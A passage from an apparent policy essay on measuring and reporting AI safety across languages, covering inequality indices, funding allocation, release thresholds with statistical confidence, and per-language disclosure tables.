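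Permanyer and colleagues propose dividing the observed inequality by the maximum possible for the same average, which gives the same result whether we count safe or unsafe answers. A simpler option for safety is to report the gap in percentage points, which is also the same size whichever we count.

### Choosing an indicator for a decision

Research funders need to know where people lack protection and where a project could succeed. A reasonable starting point is to rank languages by how many people use AI in them and by their lack of good safety datasets, using a *k* of around 0.4 so that large languages don't get all the money. If a language has no data, funders should treat it as unknown and pay for a test before a remedy.

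EQUATE, an index by Occhini and colleagues, could help judge where AI development is feasible by combining language data, digital infrastructure and social conditions. It identifies 597 languages, mostly in Africa and Asia, that seem ready for more AI development but have fewer than three language technologies or models. EQUATE doesn't measure safety or whether a community wants the technology, and relying on it alone would favour places that already have good infrastructure.

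Khanuja and colleagues suggest a way to divide a budget for labelled data. At each step, the next examples go to the language where they would most increase the speaker-weighted score and most reduce the Gini coefficient across the languages of interest. Safety researchers could adapt this method, but they would first need to measure how much safety in one language improves when examples are added in another.

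When deciding whether to release a model, the result in the worst language matters more than the average across languages, because good results in French don't help someone who writes in Bengali. Someone other than the developer should choose the languages before testing begins. After testing, native speakers should check the prompts and a sample of the answers in the language with the worst result.

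The rule should also allow for uncertainty. A regulator could require 95% confidence that the unsafe-response rate in each language is below 5%. With 60 prompts, a model would pass only if it gave no unsafe answers, but with 300 it could give up to eight. This would reward developers for testing more prompts, though if many languages are tested, a few safe models would still fail by chance.

Yong and colleagues suggest exploring different safety thresholds for different languages, based on their cultures and users. This makes sense for harms that depend on local norms, but for universal harms such as help with violence, it could be used to excuse weaker protection in languages that are harder to serve.

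An indicator meant to warn users needs to give the result for their own language, or state clearly that nobody has tested that language. Yong and colleagues ask developers to publish a disclaimer for any language in which they haven't done safety training. A list of tested languages is more useful for this than a percentage, because Yoruba speakers can't tell from "17% of supported languages" whether theirs is included.

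For all three decisions, a few separate figures are safer than one combined score. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) recommends using several measures because they are harder to game all at once. In its example, England's health service set targets for emergency department waiting times, and some hospitals responded by keeping patients in queues of ambulances. Official figures showed that 90% of patients waited less than four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they had.

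A developer could publish a table that lists, for each supported language, the unsafe-response rate with its margin of error, the over-refusal rate, the share of prompts the model understood, the origin of the prompts, and the number of users. Publishing these together makes it harder to hide a problem in any one of them. A model that refuses everything has a low unsafe-response rate but a high over-refusal rate, and the origin of the prompts shows whether the test was machine-translated from English. If a developer drops a difficult language from the test, the worst score improves, but that language's row in the table is empty.
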